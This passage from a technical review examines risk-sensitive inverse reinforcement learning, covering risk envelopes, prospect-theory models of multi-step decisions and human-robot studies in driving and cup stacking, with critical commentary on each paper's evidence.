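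The envelope can also represent ambiguity, which means not knowing the probabilities. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, explain this with Daniel Ellsberg's paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture when a red ball pays 10 dollars, and also when a black ball does instead. Whatever the utility of 10 dollars, no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains both choices, because it would have to be below 50% in the first case and above 50% in the second.

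A set of probabilities does explain these choices. If the person allows the chance of red in the unknown urn to lie anywhere from 40 to 60%, the worst-case expected prize from that urn is 4 dollars for either colour, compared with 5 dollars from the known urn. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) resolves the paradox with the extreme case, a range from 0 to 100%, which makes the worst-case expected prize zero, but any range that extends to both sides of 50% is enough.

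Singh and colleagues see it as an advantage that one model covers both risk aversion and ambiguity aversion. However, a learner cannot tell from the risk envelope alone whether a person exaggerates bad odds that she knows or guards against odds that she doesn't know.

### Cutting down the envelope

At a robotics conference in 2017, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues presented the first algorithm for inferring an envelope, which Singh and colleagues later extended. In the basic version, the learner knows the possible disturbances (such as the leader's manoeuvres) and the cost of every action under each of them. The learner starts with the probability simplex, the set of all distributions over the disturbances, which is a line segment for two disturbances and a triangle for three. Each demonstration then removes part of the simplex.

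1. The learner finds every distribution under which no small change to the demonstrated action would lower its expected cost. In the example, 4 car lengths is the best gap only if the braking probability is 40%.
2. Among these distributions, it takes the one that gives the demonstrated action the highest expected cost, τ′. Here τ′ is 8.
3. It removes every distribution under which the action would cost more than τ′. With a braking probability of q, a gap of 4 costs 4 + 10q, so the learner removes every q above 40%.

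This cut is safe because the optimality conditions guarantee that one of the distributions in step 1 gives the person's worst-case cost. That worst case therefore cannot exceed τ′, and neither can the action's cost under any other distribution in her envelope. Each demonstration thus supplies a half-space that must contain the envelope, and a computer can find this half-space quickly by solving a linear program.

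The cuts leave an outer approximation, which contains the true envelope but may be larger. In the example, the learner has found the upper end of the range but knows nothing about the lower end. A driver whose envelope runs from 0 to 40% keeps a gap of 4 car lengths, and so does a risk-neutral driver who mistakenly believes that the leader brakes 40% of the time. To tell them apart, the learner needs a task in which trouble occurs when the leader does not brake. With the same costs reversed, the cautious driver would plan as if trouble were certain and leave 6.3 car lengths, while the mistaken driver would plan for a 60% chance of trouble and leave 4.9.

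Singh and colleagues prove that the learner's predictions eventually match the person's actions exactly if the demonstrations cover all the situations of interest and costs are strictly convex in the action. The proof does not guarantee that the learner recovers the envelope itself. In a simulation with three disturbances, a ten-dimensional state and a five-dimensional action, the learner's approximation came close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations.

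However, the algorithm is fragile because it assumes that every demonstration is optimal. If the driver lets the gap shrink to 2 just once through inattention, the learner permanently removes every braking probability above 10% and treats her as risk-neutral.

### Unknown costs and longer plans

Usually the learner doesn't know the costs either. Singh and colleagues then write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as distance from the leader and jerkiness, with unknown weights. Translation invariance and positive homogeneity mean that shifting or rescaling all costs doesn't change any choices, so the weights can be restricted to non-negative values that sum to one.

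The optimality conditions now contain products of unknown probabilities and unknown weights, which a linear program cannot handle, so the learner treats each product as a single unknown. Suppose the leader brakes with probability 0.4, and the two features have weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The four products are 0.10 and 0.30 for braking, and 0.15 and 0.45 for not braking. The two braking products add up to the probability of braking, 0.4, and the two products for each feature add up to its weight. The learner narrows the set of possible products in the same way as before.

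Some tables of four numbers that sum to one cannot be produced by multiplying probabilities by weights, but the linear program does not exclude them, so the recovered set can include impossible combinations. Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the corners of the set imply similar weights, and whether each corner is close to an actual product of probabilities and weights. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones.

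Another problem in driving is that a driver plans for several things the leader might do, but the observer sees her response to only one. If the leader brakes, the observer doesn't learn what she would have done if it had accelerated. The 2017 conference paper filled in these missing responses before making each cut, which becomes intractable when the driver also plans for the leader's next manoeuvre.

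For this case, Singh and colleagues replace the cuts with maximum likelihood. They fix the orientation of the envelope's faces in advance and estimate only how far inward each face lies. In their driving study, the faces set lower and upper limits on the probability of each manoeuvre. They model the observed driving with a Boltzmann distribution that uses risk-adjusted cost instead of expected cost, and the learner searches for the limits and feature weights that make that driving most probable. This version tolerates mistakes, but it no longer guarantees that the estimate contains the true envelope or that predictions converge.

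### The driving study

Ten people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow an "erratic driver" as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, this driver did nothing, accelerated or decelerated, each with a probability of 0.3, or changed lanes with a probability of 0.1. After about a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to train the models and another to test them.

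Singh and colleagues compared the risk-sensitive learner with a risk-neutral one that used the same features, planning horizon and Boltzmann noise but computed expected costs from the true probabilities. The table shows the percentage by which the risk-sensitive learner's average prediction error was lower than the risk-neutral learner's. Negative numbers mean its error was higher.

| Driver | Distance behind leader | Relative forward speed | Sideways distance | Relative sideways speed |
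|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |

Driver 2, whom Singh and colleagues call highly risk-averse, stayed about six car lengths behind the leader on average. The risk-sensitive learner cut the prediction error for this driver by about 22%. Its advantage mattered most when the cars were close. In one such case, it gave a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral learner gave more probability to paths that closed the gap further. The risk-neutral learner did better on four occasions, mostly when the cars were five or six lengths apart and a wrong prediction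 posed little danger. For driver 5, the improvement was 13 to 14%. Driver 4 stayed about three car lengths behind, and the two learners predicted this driver's following distance and speed about equally well.

Averaged over all ten drivers, the error fell by about 11% for both the distance behind the leader and the sideways distance, even though Singh and colleagues attribute the drivers' risk mainly to the leader's braking and accelerating. For Driver 4, who was supposedly risk-neutral, errors in the sideways measures fell by 12 to 14%. The sideways errors were small, at less than half a metre, but the pattern suggests that some of the improvement came from a more flexible model rather than from capturing risk aversion.

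### Attitudes or beliefs?

The drivers knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. They had seen about 40 examples in the minute of training before the test, and may have misjudged how often the leader braked. The risk-neutral learner could not represent such a mistake because it used the true probabilities, whereas the risk-sensitive learner could fit whatever probabilities suited each driver. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of modelling risk aversion from the effect of allowing for mistaken beliefs. A fairer test would include a risk-neutral learner that also estimates the driver's beliefs, which needs only three extra parameters for four manoeuvres. The study does not report such a test.

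Driver 2's envelope put the probability of braking between about 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. This is a reason to suspect that the driver had wrong beliefs about the odds. If a person knows the odds and dislikes risk, her envelope contains the true distribution, since otherwise she would value some gambles above their average worth. Taken literally, driver 2's envelope implies that the driver would pay 5 dollars for a ticket that pays 10 if the leader brakes, although the ticket is worth only 3 on average. Probability weighting is an unlikely explanation, because the 1992 formula for losses turns a probability of 0.3 into a decision weight of just 0.33.

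The two explanations predict different behaviour once the driver knows the true odds. A driver who overestimated the chance of braking should then follow more closely, while one who dislikes the risk should not.

Driver 5 is harder to interpret. The inferred envelope gave the leader's braking a very low probability and its acceleration a wide range of probabilities. Singh and colleagues say this ambiguity about acceleration led the driver to brake early and keep a safe distance, but someone who thinks the leader will hardly ever brake has less reason to do so. The feature weights also differed a lot between the two models. The weight on falling too far behind was 0.64 in the risk-sensitive model and 0.23 in the risk-neutral one, so the fit may have traded off feature weights against probabilities.

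A wide envelope is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the driver is unsure of the odds or that the learner has too little data. Singh and colleagues attribute some wrong predictions for driver 2 to overfitting and expect more training data to narrow the envelope. The cutting algorithm has this problem by design, since it starts with the largest possible envelope and so predicts extreme caution when it has little data.

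Coherent measures also represent risk seeking poorly. Adding distributions to the envelope never lowers the worst-case cost, so the least cautious person they can represent who knows the true odds is risk-neutral. Tversky and Kahneman's students priced a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, but any coherent measure whose envelope contains the true probability gives a value of at most 5 dollars. The model can fit such a person only if the envelope moves away from the truth, which again looks like a mistaken belief. In a similar driving experiment, Chen and colleagues describe a "risk-seeking" participant who kept up a high speed for about four seconds while the gap closed rapidly. They attribute this to the participant's belief that the leader was unlikely to brake.

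### Choosing informative questions

Many demonstrations give the learner no new information. If a driver has already shown how she guards against braking, another example of the same caution cuts away only what earlier examples already removed. Chen and colleagues report that the envelope inferred for one participant in the 2017 conference study still covered almost the whole simplex at the end. They therefore let the robot choose its own manoeuvres, since the robot is often the source of the disturbance. For each manoeuvre, it predicts the directions in which the person's response would cut the envelope, and it favours manoeuvres whose cuts would differ most from earlier ones.

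They tested this on six randomly generated systems with simulated experts, running each method 30 times. The active learner's predictions improved faster and varied less between runs. They did not directly compare the methods on human drivers, because participants changed their style between runs to do better. This also counts against the method's assumption of a fixed envelope. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adjust their assessment of risk to the disturbances they see.

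In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023), the learner sets the probabilities of every outcome under each action, and the person picks the action she prefers. If she understands the stated probabilities, this removes most of the doubt about what she believes. The learner has a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels.

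A good question is one where two candidate risk measures lead to different answers. Suppose a person must accept either a 60% chance of losing 50 dollars or a 20% chance of losing 100. Someone who looks at the average loss in the worst half of cases compares 50 dollars with 40, and takes the 20% chance of losing 100. Someone who looks at the worst 30% compares 50 dollars with 67, and takes the 60% chance of losing 50. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a question exists for any two different candidates on the list if there are at least three levels of cost. With only two levels, everyone picks the option with the lower chance of the worse outcome, so the learner can't infer anything about risk aversion from the answers.

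After each answer, the learner computes each candidate's regret, which is the extra risk that the chosen option carries under that candidate's measure. It then weights each candidate in proportion to exp(−k × total regret), where k sets the speed of learning. Next, it asks the question that best separates the two leading candidates, or the one that best separates candidates on average.

In simulations with 36 candidates, the learner needed up to 5,000 rounds to settle on the right one when questions were random, and far fewer when they were chosen. Raising k speeds up learning but can make the learner settle on a wrong candidate. Cheng and colleagues also simulated a person whose risk parameter, 0.24, lay midway between two of the 21 candidates. The learner settled on a neighbouring candidate with chosen questions but remained undecided with random ones.

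These simulated people never made mistakes. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) allow for wrong answers and a much broader class of attitudes. They argue that coherent measures cover only part of the preferences seen in practice. In their class, a function h reweights the probability that the cost exceeds each level. Since h can take almost any shape, it can represent value-at-risk, a dislike of variability and risk seeking. Each question offers a choice between two portfolios, with a table of possible losses for each.

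In this method, each answer raises the weight of the candidates that predicted it, relative to the others, by the same factor, so one mistake does limited damage. Liu and colleagues prove that the weight on the true candidate approaches 100% at a roughly exponential rate if the person's probability of picking her preferred option stays above some fixed level greater than one half. The guarantee is far too loose for planning a questionnaire. With ten candidates, a person who answers correctly 80% of the time, and one question in ten chosen at random for exploration, the bound is uninformative at 95% confidence until about 200 million questions. Actual learning should be much faster, because the proof counts only the progress from exploratory questions.

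### Inferring a distribution of rewards

All these methods treat the reward or cost of a given outcome as a fixed number and infer the attitude to risk. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) instead fixes the risk measure in advance and infers how much the reward itself varies. It aims to capture information that a learner loses when it matches only average rewards.

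Their learner compares the distribution of total reward earned by the expert with the distribution earned by its own current policy. One distribution first-order dominates another if, for every reward level, it is at least as likely to exceed that level. The learner adjusts the reward distribution to reduce the places where the expert's total fails to dominate its own. It then improves its policy using the chosen risk measure, normally CVaR at 5%, and repeats both steps.

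In a small grid world, a simulated risk-averse agent could choose between a goal with a reliable reward and one whose reward had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method identified both goals as rewarding and located the variance at the uncertain one, whereas a Bayesian method that matched only means missed the variance. On three simulated robots, whose experts had learned to avoid rare and serious failures, the method came close to or matched the experts' scores. On one, a running robot, it scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for simple imitation. In recordings of mice exploring an arena, the inferred average rewards correlated at about 0.3 with measured dopamine.

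This method does not remove the ambiguity between reward and risk attitude. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the average of the worst 5% lies about 2.06 standard deviations below the mean, so an agent that uses this measure values the uncertain goal at −1.06. A learner that assumed the agent averages the worst half of cases would need a standard deviation of about 2.6 to give the goal the same value. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of measure had little effect on performance if it was reasonably close to the expert's own attitude, and they leave learning that attitude from demonstrations to future work.

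## How do risk attitudes enter decisions made over many steps?

A driver makes a new decision every few seconds, so a learner that infers her rewards from her driving has to assume what her risk attitude applies to. It might apply to each reward as it arrives, only to the total at the end, or to surprises, meaning the difference between what happened and what she expected. Even with the same parameters, these assumptions can lead to opposite predictions.

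Suppose someone can bet on a fair coin, winning 200 dollars on heads and losing 100 on tails. With the 1992 exponent and loss aversion, and no probability weighting, one bet has a value of −11.8, so she declines it. If she judges each reward separately, two bets have a value of −23.6, so she declines both. Together, the two bets give her a 25% chance of winning 400 dollars, a 50% chance of winning 100 and a 25% chance of losing 200. If she judges only the total, they have a value of 17.9, so she accepts them.

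The prediction also depends on her reference point after the first bet, when she is either 200 dollars ahead or 100 behind. If she still measures gains and losses from her starting balance, she takes the second bet in both cases. If she measures them from her new balance, she evaluates the second bet as a single bet and declines it. She then abandons a plan she preferred before the first bet, although her exponent and loss aversion have not changed.

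### Why long plans are hard to compute

Researchers usually model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. In each state the person picks an action, which earns a reward and leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the person's rule for picking actions, and the return is the sum of their rewards. For a risk-neutral person, dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the last action. It uses a recursive formula, the Bellman equation, which omits past rewards because they add the same amount to the return from every option.

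With a curved utility function, a planner usually can't ignore past earnings, since the next 100 dollars may matter less to someone who has already earned 1,000. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that dynamic programming can optimise exactly for only two kinds of attitude to the return, risk neutrality and exponential utility, neither of which changes with past earnings.

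For other attitudes, a planner can treat the accumulated reward as part of the state. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) applies all of CPT to the return, with a fixed reference point. It shows that an optimal policy can depend only on the current state, the time and the accumulated reward. But probability weighting rules out a Bellman equation, and in some problems the best policy randomises between actions.

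For example, a person with linear utility and γ = 0.61 values a 50% chance of 50 dollars at 21.0 dollars and a 12% chance of 100 dollars at 20.4 dollars. Tossing a coin to choose between these gambles gives her a 25% chance of 50 dollars and a 6% chance of 100 dollars. She values this mixture at 23.4 dollars, because the weighting function inflates the small chance of the larger prize. Once the coin has landed, however, she prefers the 50% chance of 50 dollars, whichever side came up.

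*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) calls a problem time-consistent if the original plan stays optimal when the person solves the problem again later, after seeing some of the random outcomes. The coin-tosser's problem is not time-consistent. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) avoids this inconsistency by nesting, or applying the risk measure at every step to the immediate cost plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. Nesting restores a dynamic programming equation, and the plan made at the start remains optimal.

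### Applying the value function to surprises

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use nesting to bring parts of prospect theory into IRL. They model the person as a Q-learner. Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, the learner compares this estimate with what happened:

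y = r + d · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′.

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and d is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The difference y is the temporal difference, or prediction error. Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction of y to the estimate. Ratliff and Mazumdar first pass y through a prospect-style value function v:

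Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · v(y), where η is the learning rate.

A disappointment then moves the estimate more than an equally large pleasant surprise. The estimate settles where the two balance, at E[v(y)] = 0. For the coin bet with the 1992 parameters, that is about −15 dollars. Relative to that estimate, heads is a pleasant surprise of 215 dollars and tails a disappointment of 85, and the two have equal weight. Because the estimate is negative, she declines the bet.

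The reference point in this model is the person's own expectation, which changes with every state. Someone who has already won 1,000 dollars therefore behaves exactly like someone who has won nothing. Adding past winnings to the state would make no difference, as long as they don't affect future rewards. In the journal version, which has the same title, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019) note that people may use the status quo, past experience or recent expectations as reference points. They fix the reference point for prediction errors at zero and leave open how to estimate it.

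### Smoothing and the inverse step

The usual value function causes trouble at the reference point. With an exponent below 1, its slope becomes infinite as y approaches zero. The proof that the estimates converge requires a step size no larger than one divided by the steepest slope, so no step size is safe. Ratliff and Mazumdar shift each half of the curve by a small constant ε:

v(y) = k₊(y + ε)^ζ₊ − k₊ε^ζ₊ for y > 0, and v(y) = −k₋(−y + ε)^ζ₋ + k₋ε^ζ₋ for y ≤ 0.

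The exponents ζ₊ and ζ₋ set the curvature for gains and losses, and the ratio of k₋ to k₊ corresponds to λ. With k₊ = 1, an exponent of 0.7 and ε = 0.01, the slope just above zero is about 2.8 instead of infinite. As ε shrinks, the function approaches the original.

The inverse step estimates these parameters from observed states and actions, given the rewards and transition probabilities. It assumes the person follows the Boltzmann model with Q in place of expected reward.

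1. The learner guesses the parameters and repeats the Q-learning update, averaged over the possible outcomes, until the estimates settle.
2. It works out how each Q value would change if each parameter changed slightly. A parameter affects Q directly, through the shape of v, and indirectly, through the values of later states. The derivative therefore satisfies a recursive equation of its own, which the learner solves by the same kind of repetition.
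3. It moves the parameters in the direction that makes the observed actions more probable, then returns to the first step.

This search can stop at a local optimum, so in the grid-world tests Ratliff and Mazumdar ran it from five random starting points and kept the best result.

### The grid-world and ride-sharing tests

In the first test, simulated agents crossed a grid. One end square gave a reward of 1 and others gave −1, while ordinary squares gave 0.1 or −0.1. Each move had a 93% chance of going in the intended direction. Agents with different parameters took different routes, and the learner saw 1,000 journeys from each. With the smoothed function, the learned and true action probabilities differed by about 0.01 on average (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). With the original function, the differences ranged from 0.015 to 0.047, and fitting was slower.

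The learner also fitted the wrong model, an exponential value function, to 10,000 journeys by a prospect-theory agent. The error was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the correct model, but the learned agent's most likely route was still correct. Reproducing a route is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the right risk attitude. The errors also measure behaviour rather than parameters, and some parameters cannot be recovered. Doubling both k₊ and k₋ leaves the balance E[v(y)] = 0 unchanged, so only their ratio can be inferred from behaviour.

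The ride-sharing test used real prices and travel times from Uber in Washington, D.C., but the passengers were simulated. Every few minutes, a passenger chose to ride at the current price or wait, while the price multiplier moved between 1.0 and 2.2 and the satisfaction from the ride declined. Passengers still waiting at the end had to ride. The learned policies again came close to the true ones, with average errors of at most about 0.013. More loss-averse passengers were more likely to ride immediately, which makes sense because waiting can bring a higher price for a less satisfying trip.

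The effect of curvature is less clear. Ratliff and Mazumdar write in the text that more risk-averse passengers were more likely to ride, but in the caption to the same plots they write that these passengers were less likely to. They explain the pattern by whether the expected reward is positive or negative, but in their model a gain is any outcome better than the passenger expected, so even a ride with a negative reward can be a gain.

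Ratliff and Mazumdar note that the method can capture probability weighting only when there are two possible events. One outcome is then a pleasant surprise and the other a disappointment, so weighting losses more has the same effect as raising their probability. With exponents of 1 and losses weighted 2.25 times as much as gains, a person treats a 50% chance of the worse outcome like a 69% chance. This equivalence fails when there are more outcomes. For example, the model cannot represent a passenger who exaggerates the small chance of a 2.2 multiplier but judges the chance of a 1.4 multiplier correctly, because the loss weight k₋ applies to every disappointment, however rare.

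### Applying utility to the total return

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the person maximises E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)], the expected utility of her total return over H decisions. The utility function U can be any continuous, strictly increasing function. If it is linear, or if nothing in the environment is random, the model reduces to ordinary risk-neutral inverse reinforcement learning.

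Their example is a choice between 50 euros for certain and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to take the gamble if they already have 1,000 euros and to refuse it if they have nothing. A single utility function, such as the square root of a person's total money, can produce both choices if the chance of winning is 40%.

| Money already earned | Utility of the safe option | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice |
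|---|---|---|---|
| 0 euros | 7.07 | 4.90 | safe option |
| 1,000 euros | 32.40 | 32.54 | gamble |

If a person's choices depend on her past earnings, a learner that ignores those earnings sees her choose differently in the same state and must treat the variation as noise. If she chooses each of two options half the time, the Boltzmann model implies that she values them equally. The person can also do worse by ignoring her own earnings. Lazzati and Metelli construct a problem with four decisions and utilities from 0 to 4 in which the best policy that ignores past earnings falls 0.5 short of the optimum.

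The number of states needed to track exact earnings can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to a grid to keep this number manageable. They also assume the rewards are known and infer only the utility function, so they do not have to separate reward from utility curvature. They describe learning both the rewards and the utility function as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem.

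### Which utility functions fit the behaviour

Even when the rewards are known, many utility functions can explain a person's behaviour in one environment. If the person with no money refuses the gamble at a 40% chance of winning, this shows only that 50 euros have more than 40% of the utility of 150 euros. The true share could be 45% or 58%, for example. If the chance of winning rises to 50%, she would gamble in the first case and refuse in the second.

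Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both explain a person's behaviour perfectly, yet share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Imitation is also unsafe in the original environment, because a policy that is almost optimal under one function can be much worse under the other.

Observing a person in more environments helps identify their utility function because the person faces different gambles in each one. If the same person prefers a sure 50 euros to a 50% chance of 150, but prefers a 60% chance of 150 to the sure 50, the utility of 50 euros must lie between 50 and 60% of the utility of 150. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner could identify the whole utility function if it saw all of the person's deterministic optimal policies in every possible environment with at least three states, two actions and two decisions. No learner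 will have such data, so the proof shows only that varied environments can remove the ambiguity in principle.

Two algorithms, CATY-UL and TRACTOR-UL, work with finite data. CATY-UL tests a proposed utility function by calculating how much less expected utility the person's behaviour achieves than the best policy, summed over environments, and accepts the function if the total is small. TRACTOR-UL searches for an acceptable function. It finds the best policy for its current guess, lowers the utility of returns that this policy produces more often than the person does, and raises the utility of those it produces less often. It then adjusts the result so that utility never falls as the return grows.

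### What fifteen participants did

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a game with five decisions and four levels. Staying at one of the upper three levels paid 30, 100 or 500 euros. Players could instead earn nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up, or take double pay with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level. The questions varied the level, the stage of the game and the money earned so far. Ten of the 15 chose differently depending on how much they had earned, which no policy based only on level and stage can reproduce. The choices were hypothetical, and stating past earnings in the questions may have encouraged people to consider them.

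The researchers then calculated the percentage of the best achievable expected utility that each participant's policy gave up. The average was 28% under linear utility, 13% under square-root utility and 45% under squared utility. They take the lower loss under the square root as evidence that a risk-averse model fits better than the risk-neutral one, but the measure itself could produce much of the difference. If one policy is certain to earn 28% less than another, it gives up 15% under the square root and 48% under the square, whatever the person's attitude to risk. The participants' averages are close to these figures, so they are weak evidence about which utility function the participants had.

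Lazzati and Metelli also asked participants about single gambles and used the answers to fit a separate utility function for each person. These functions gave an average loss of 22%, worse than using the square root for everyone, although for one participant the loss was 2% instead of 25%. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people may struggle to carry their attitude to single gambles over to decisions with several steps, and that the square root may suit this game. Two participants' policies gave up 1% or less under all four functions, so their behaviour barely distinguished between the functions.

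A learner that only needs to imitate someone doesn't have to choose a utility function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, train an agent to reproduce the person's whole distribution of returns. Policies that ignore past earnings can produce a very different distribution, even with only three decisions, but copying the person's average behaviour for each state, stage and level of earnings reproduces it exactly. However, this doesn't show how the person would act if the odds changed.

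### Tractability, consistency and realism

| | Value function on prediction errors | Utility of total return | CPT on total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed to plan | current state | state, time and earnings | state, time and earnings |
| Keeps to its original plan | yes | yes, if the starting point stays fixed | not always |
| Past earnings can change choices | no | yes | yes |
| Gives rare events extra weight | only with two outcomes | no | yes |

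Ratliff and Mazumdar's model is the easiest to compute, but nesting can make a person implausibly cautious about long sequences. Without discounting, she values each coin bet at about −15 dollars and ten bets at about −146 dollars. Yet the ten bets together have an expected gain of 500 dollars and only a 17% chance of a net loss. Some people might still refuse them, but in the model she refuses any number of bets.

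Applying utility to the total return avoids this and can explain why people respond to past earnings. It can also include loss aversion around a fixed reference point, since U may bend sharply at any amount. However, the learner needs a starting point for the total. The lab game had an obvious beginning, but a driver's or investor's record may not, and counting from the start of the day rather than the year can change which gambles the model predicts people will take.

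Applying CPT to the total return gives the richest account of single gambles, but anyone inferring its parameters must also decide whether a person follows her original plan or reconsiders as she goes, since the same series of choices can imply different parameters in the two cases. Lepel and Barakat do not have to decide this, because they take the utility and weighting functions as known and leave inferring them to future work.

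## Do robots work better when they expect prospect-theory behaviour?

A robot that shares a task with someone often needs to know only what she will do next, such as which cup she will reach for. If it already knows the rewards, it can use CPT to predict her choice instead of inferring what she wants. Kwon and colleagues built such a robot and compared it with one that used the Boltzmann model. People finished a task faster with the CPT robot, but the experiments are better evidence that using CPT helps the robot than that people actually follow CPT.

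### From distorted values to a plan

The CPT robot works in four steps.

1. For each action the person could take, it lists the possible outcomes with their probabilities and rewards.
2. It calculates the CPT value of each action from this list. (Kwon and colleagues also rescale the decision weights to sum to one, which the 1992 theory does not do for gambles that mix gains and losses.)
3. It puts these values into the Boltzmann formula to get a probability for each action.
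4. It chooses the action of its own that has the highest expected reward, given those probabilities.

Suppose an autonomous car is waiting to turn left across the path of a driver who is approaching a yellow light. By turning immediately, the car gains 5 units of reward if she stops and loses 95 if she doesn't, so it should turn only if she is more than 95% likely to stop. If accelerating has the higher expected reward for her, the Boltzmann model gives at most a 50% chance that she stops, so the car waits. A CPT model fitted to cautious drivers might give a 98% chance, in which case the car would turn.

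A CPT model would make the car wait for a driver who likes to beat the light. Kwon and colleagues stress that this differs from a robot that always plays safe. The risk is that the car's decision to turn or wait now depends on the prediction. If the true probability that the driver stops is 90%, turning loses an average of 5 units.

### The yellow-light survey

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light would mean a 500-dollar ticket, while stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time, so the expected cost of a ticket from accelerating was 475 or 25 dollars. Under these rewards, stopping was the better choice at 95% and accelerating was better at 5%.

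Some questions gave the percentage chance that the light would turn red, some reported how often it had turned red for earlier cars, and some said only that it might turn red. People had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked. Most chose to stop at both risk levels, even though stopping was the worse choice when the risk was 5%. They chose the better option 93% of the time when it was better by a wide margin, so carelessness alone does not explain their choices.

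The researchers fitted both models to the answers and scored them by the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares of stopping and accelerating are from the actual ones. CPT averaged −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3, where lower is better. The models did about equally well when the light usually turned red, so CPT's whole advantage came from the low-risk condition, where most people made the choice that the Boltzmann model cannot rank first.

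In a follow-up simulation, Kwon and colleagues kept the chance of a red light at 95% and varied the share of drivers who accelerated. CPT again fitted better when drivers chose badly, this time by being reckless. They conclude that the model can explain aggressive drivers as well as cautious ones. But fitting one kind of behaviour is weak evidence for a model that could also fit the opposite behaviour in the same situation. The fitted distortions also differ between the survey's two risk levels, which suggests that the researchers estimated separate parameters for each. A stricter test would use the same parameters for both risk levels.

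### Stacking cups with a robot arm

In the other two studies, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower took more effort and earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood and nothing if it fell. It fell 80% of the time, so its expected value was 21 points.

Fifty online participants watched five videos of each tower, then said which they would build. The stable tower stood every time, and the unstable one fell in four of its five videos. Most participants chose the stable tower (84% in the preliminary studies, according to Stanford AI Lab's account of the project). The log KL divergence was −8.7 for CPT and −1.3 for the Boltzmann model.

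Ten people then came to the lab, six of whom had worked with the robot before. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with the CPT robot and one with the Boltzmann robot. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann robot predicted the unstable one, so it often reached for a cup that its partner wanted and had to plan a new movement.

People finished sooner with the CPT robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. The difference in distance is borderline, with a t-statistic of 2.24 against a threshold of 2.26 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. Kwon and colleagues use distance as a measure of safety, but it mainly reflects how often the robot got in the way. Participants rated the CPT robot as more efficient and marginally preferred it. They also rated it higher on how well it understood and predicted them, but not significantly.

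The robot's advantage came from expecting people to build the stable tower. A robot told that most people build it could have reached for the same cup without any theory of risk.

### How much of this is evidence for CPT?

The towers differ by one point in expected value. The unstable tower is the better choice only if it stands more than 19.05% of the time, and five videos or ten practice rounds are too few to tell 20% from 19%. Someone who built the stable tower may have slightly underestimated the other tower's chances, or may dislike watching cups fall.

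The Boltzmann model was also a weak baseline. If 84% of people choose the stable tower, a model that gives each tower a 50% chance has a log KL divergence of about −1.4, so the Boltzmann model's reported −1.3 is roughly what random guessing would score. The CPT model has six parameters, compared with one for the Boltzmann model, and the online study provided only one number to fit, the share of people who chose the stable tower. The CPT model's score of −8.7 means that it typically came within about one percentage point of that share, which is unsurprising with so many parameters.

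A model with only one more parameter than the Boltzmann model could have done the same. The table compares three ways of valuing the towers.

| Model | Value of stable tower | Value of unstable tower | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points | 20 | 21 | unstable |
| Utility x^0.88, true probabilities | 14.0 | 12.0 | stable |
| CPT with the 1992 parameters | 14.0 | 15.7 | unstable |

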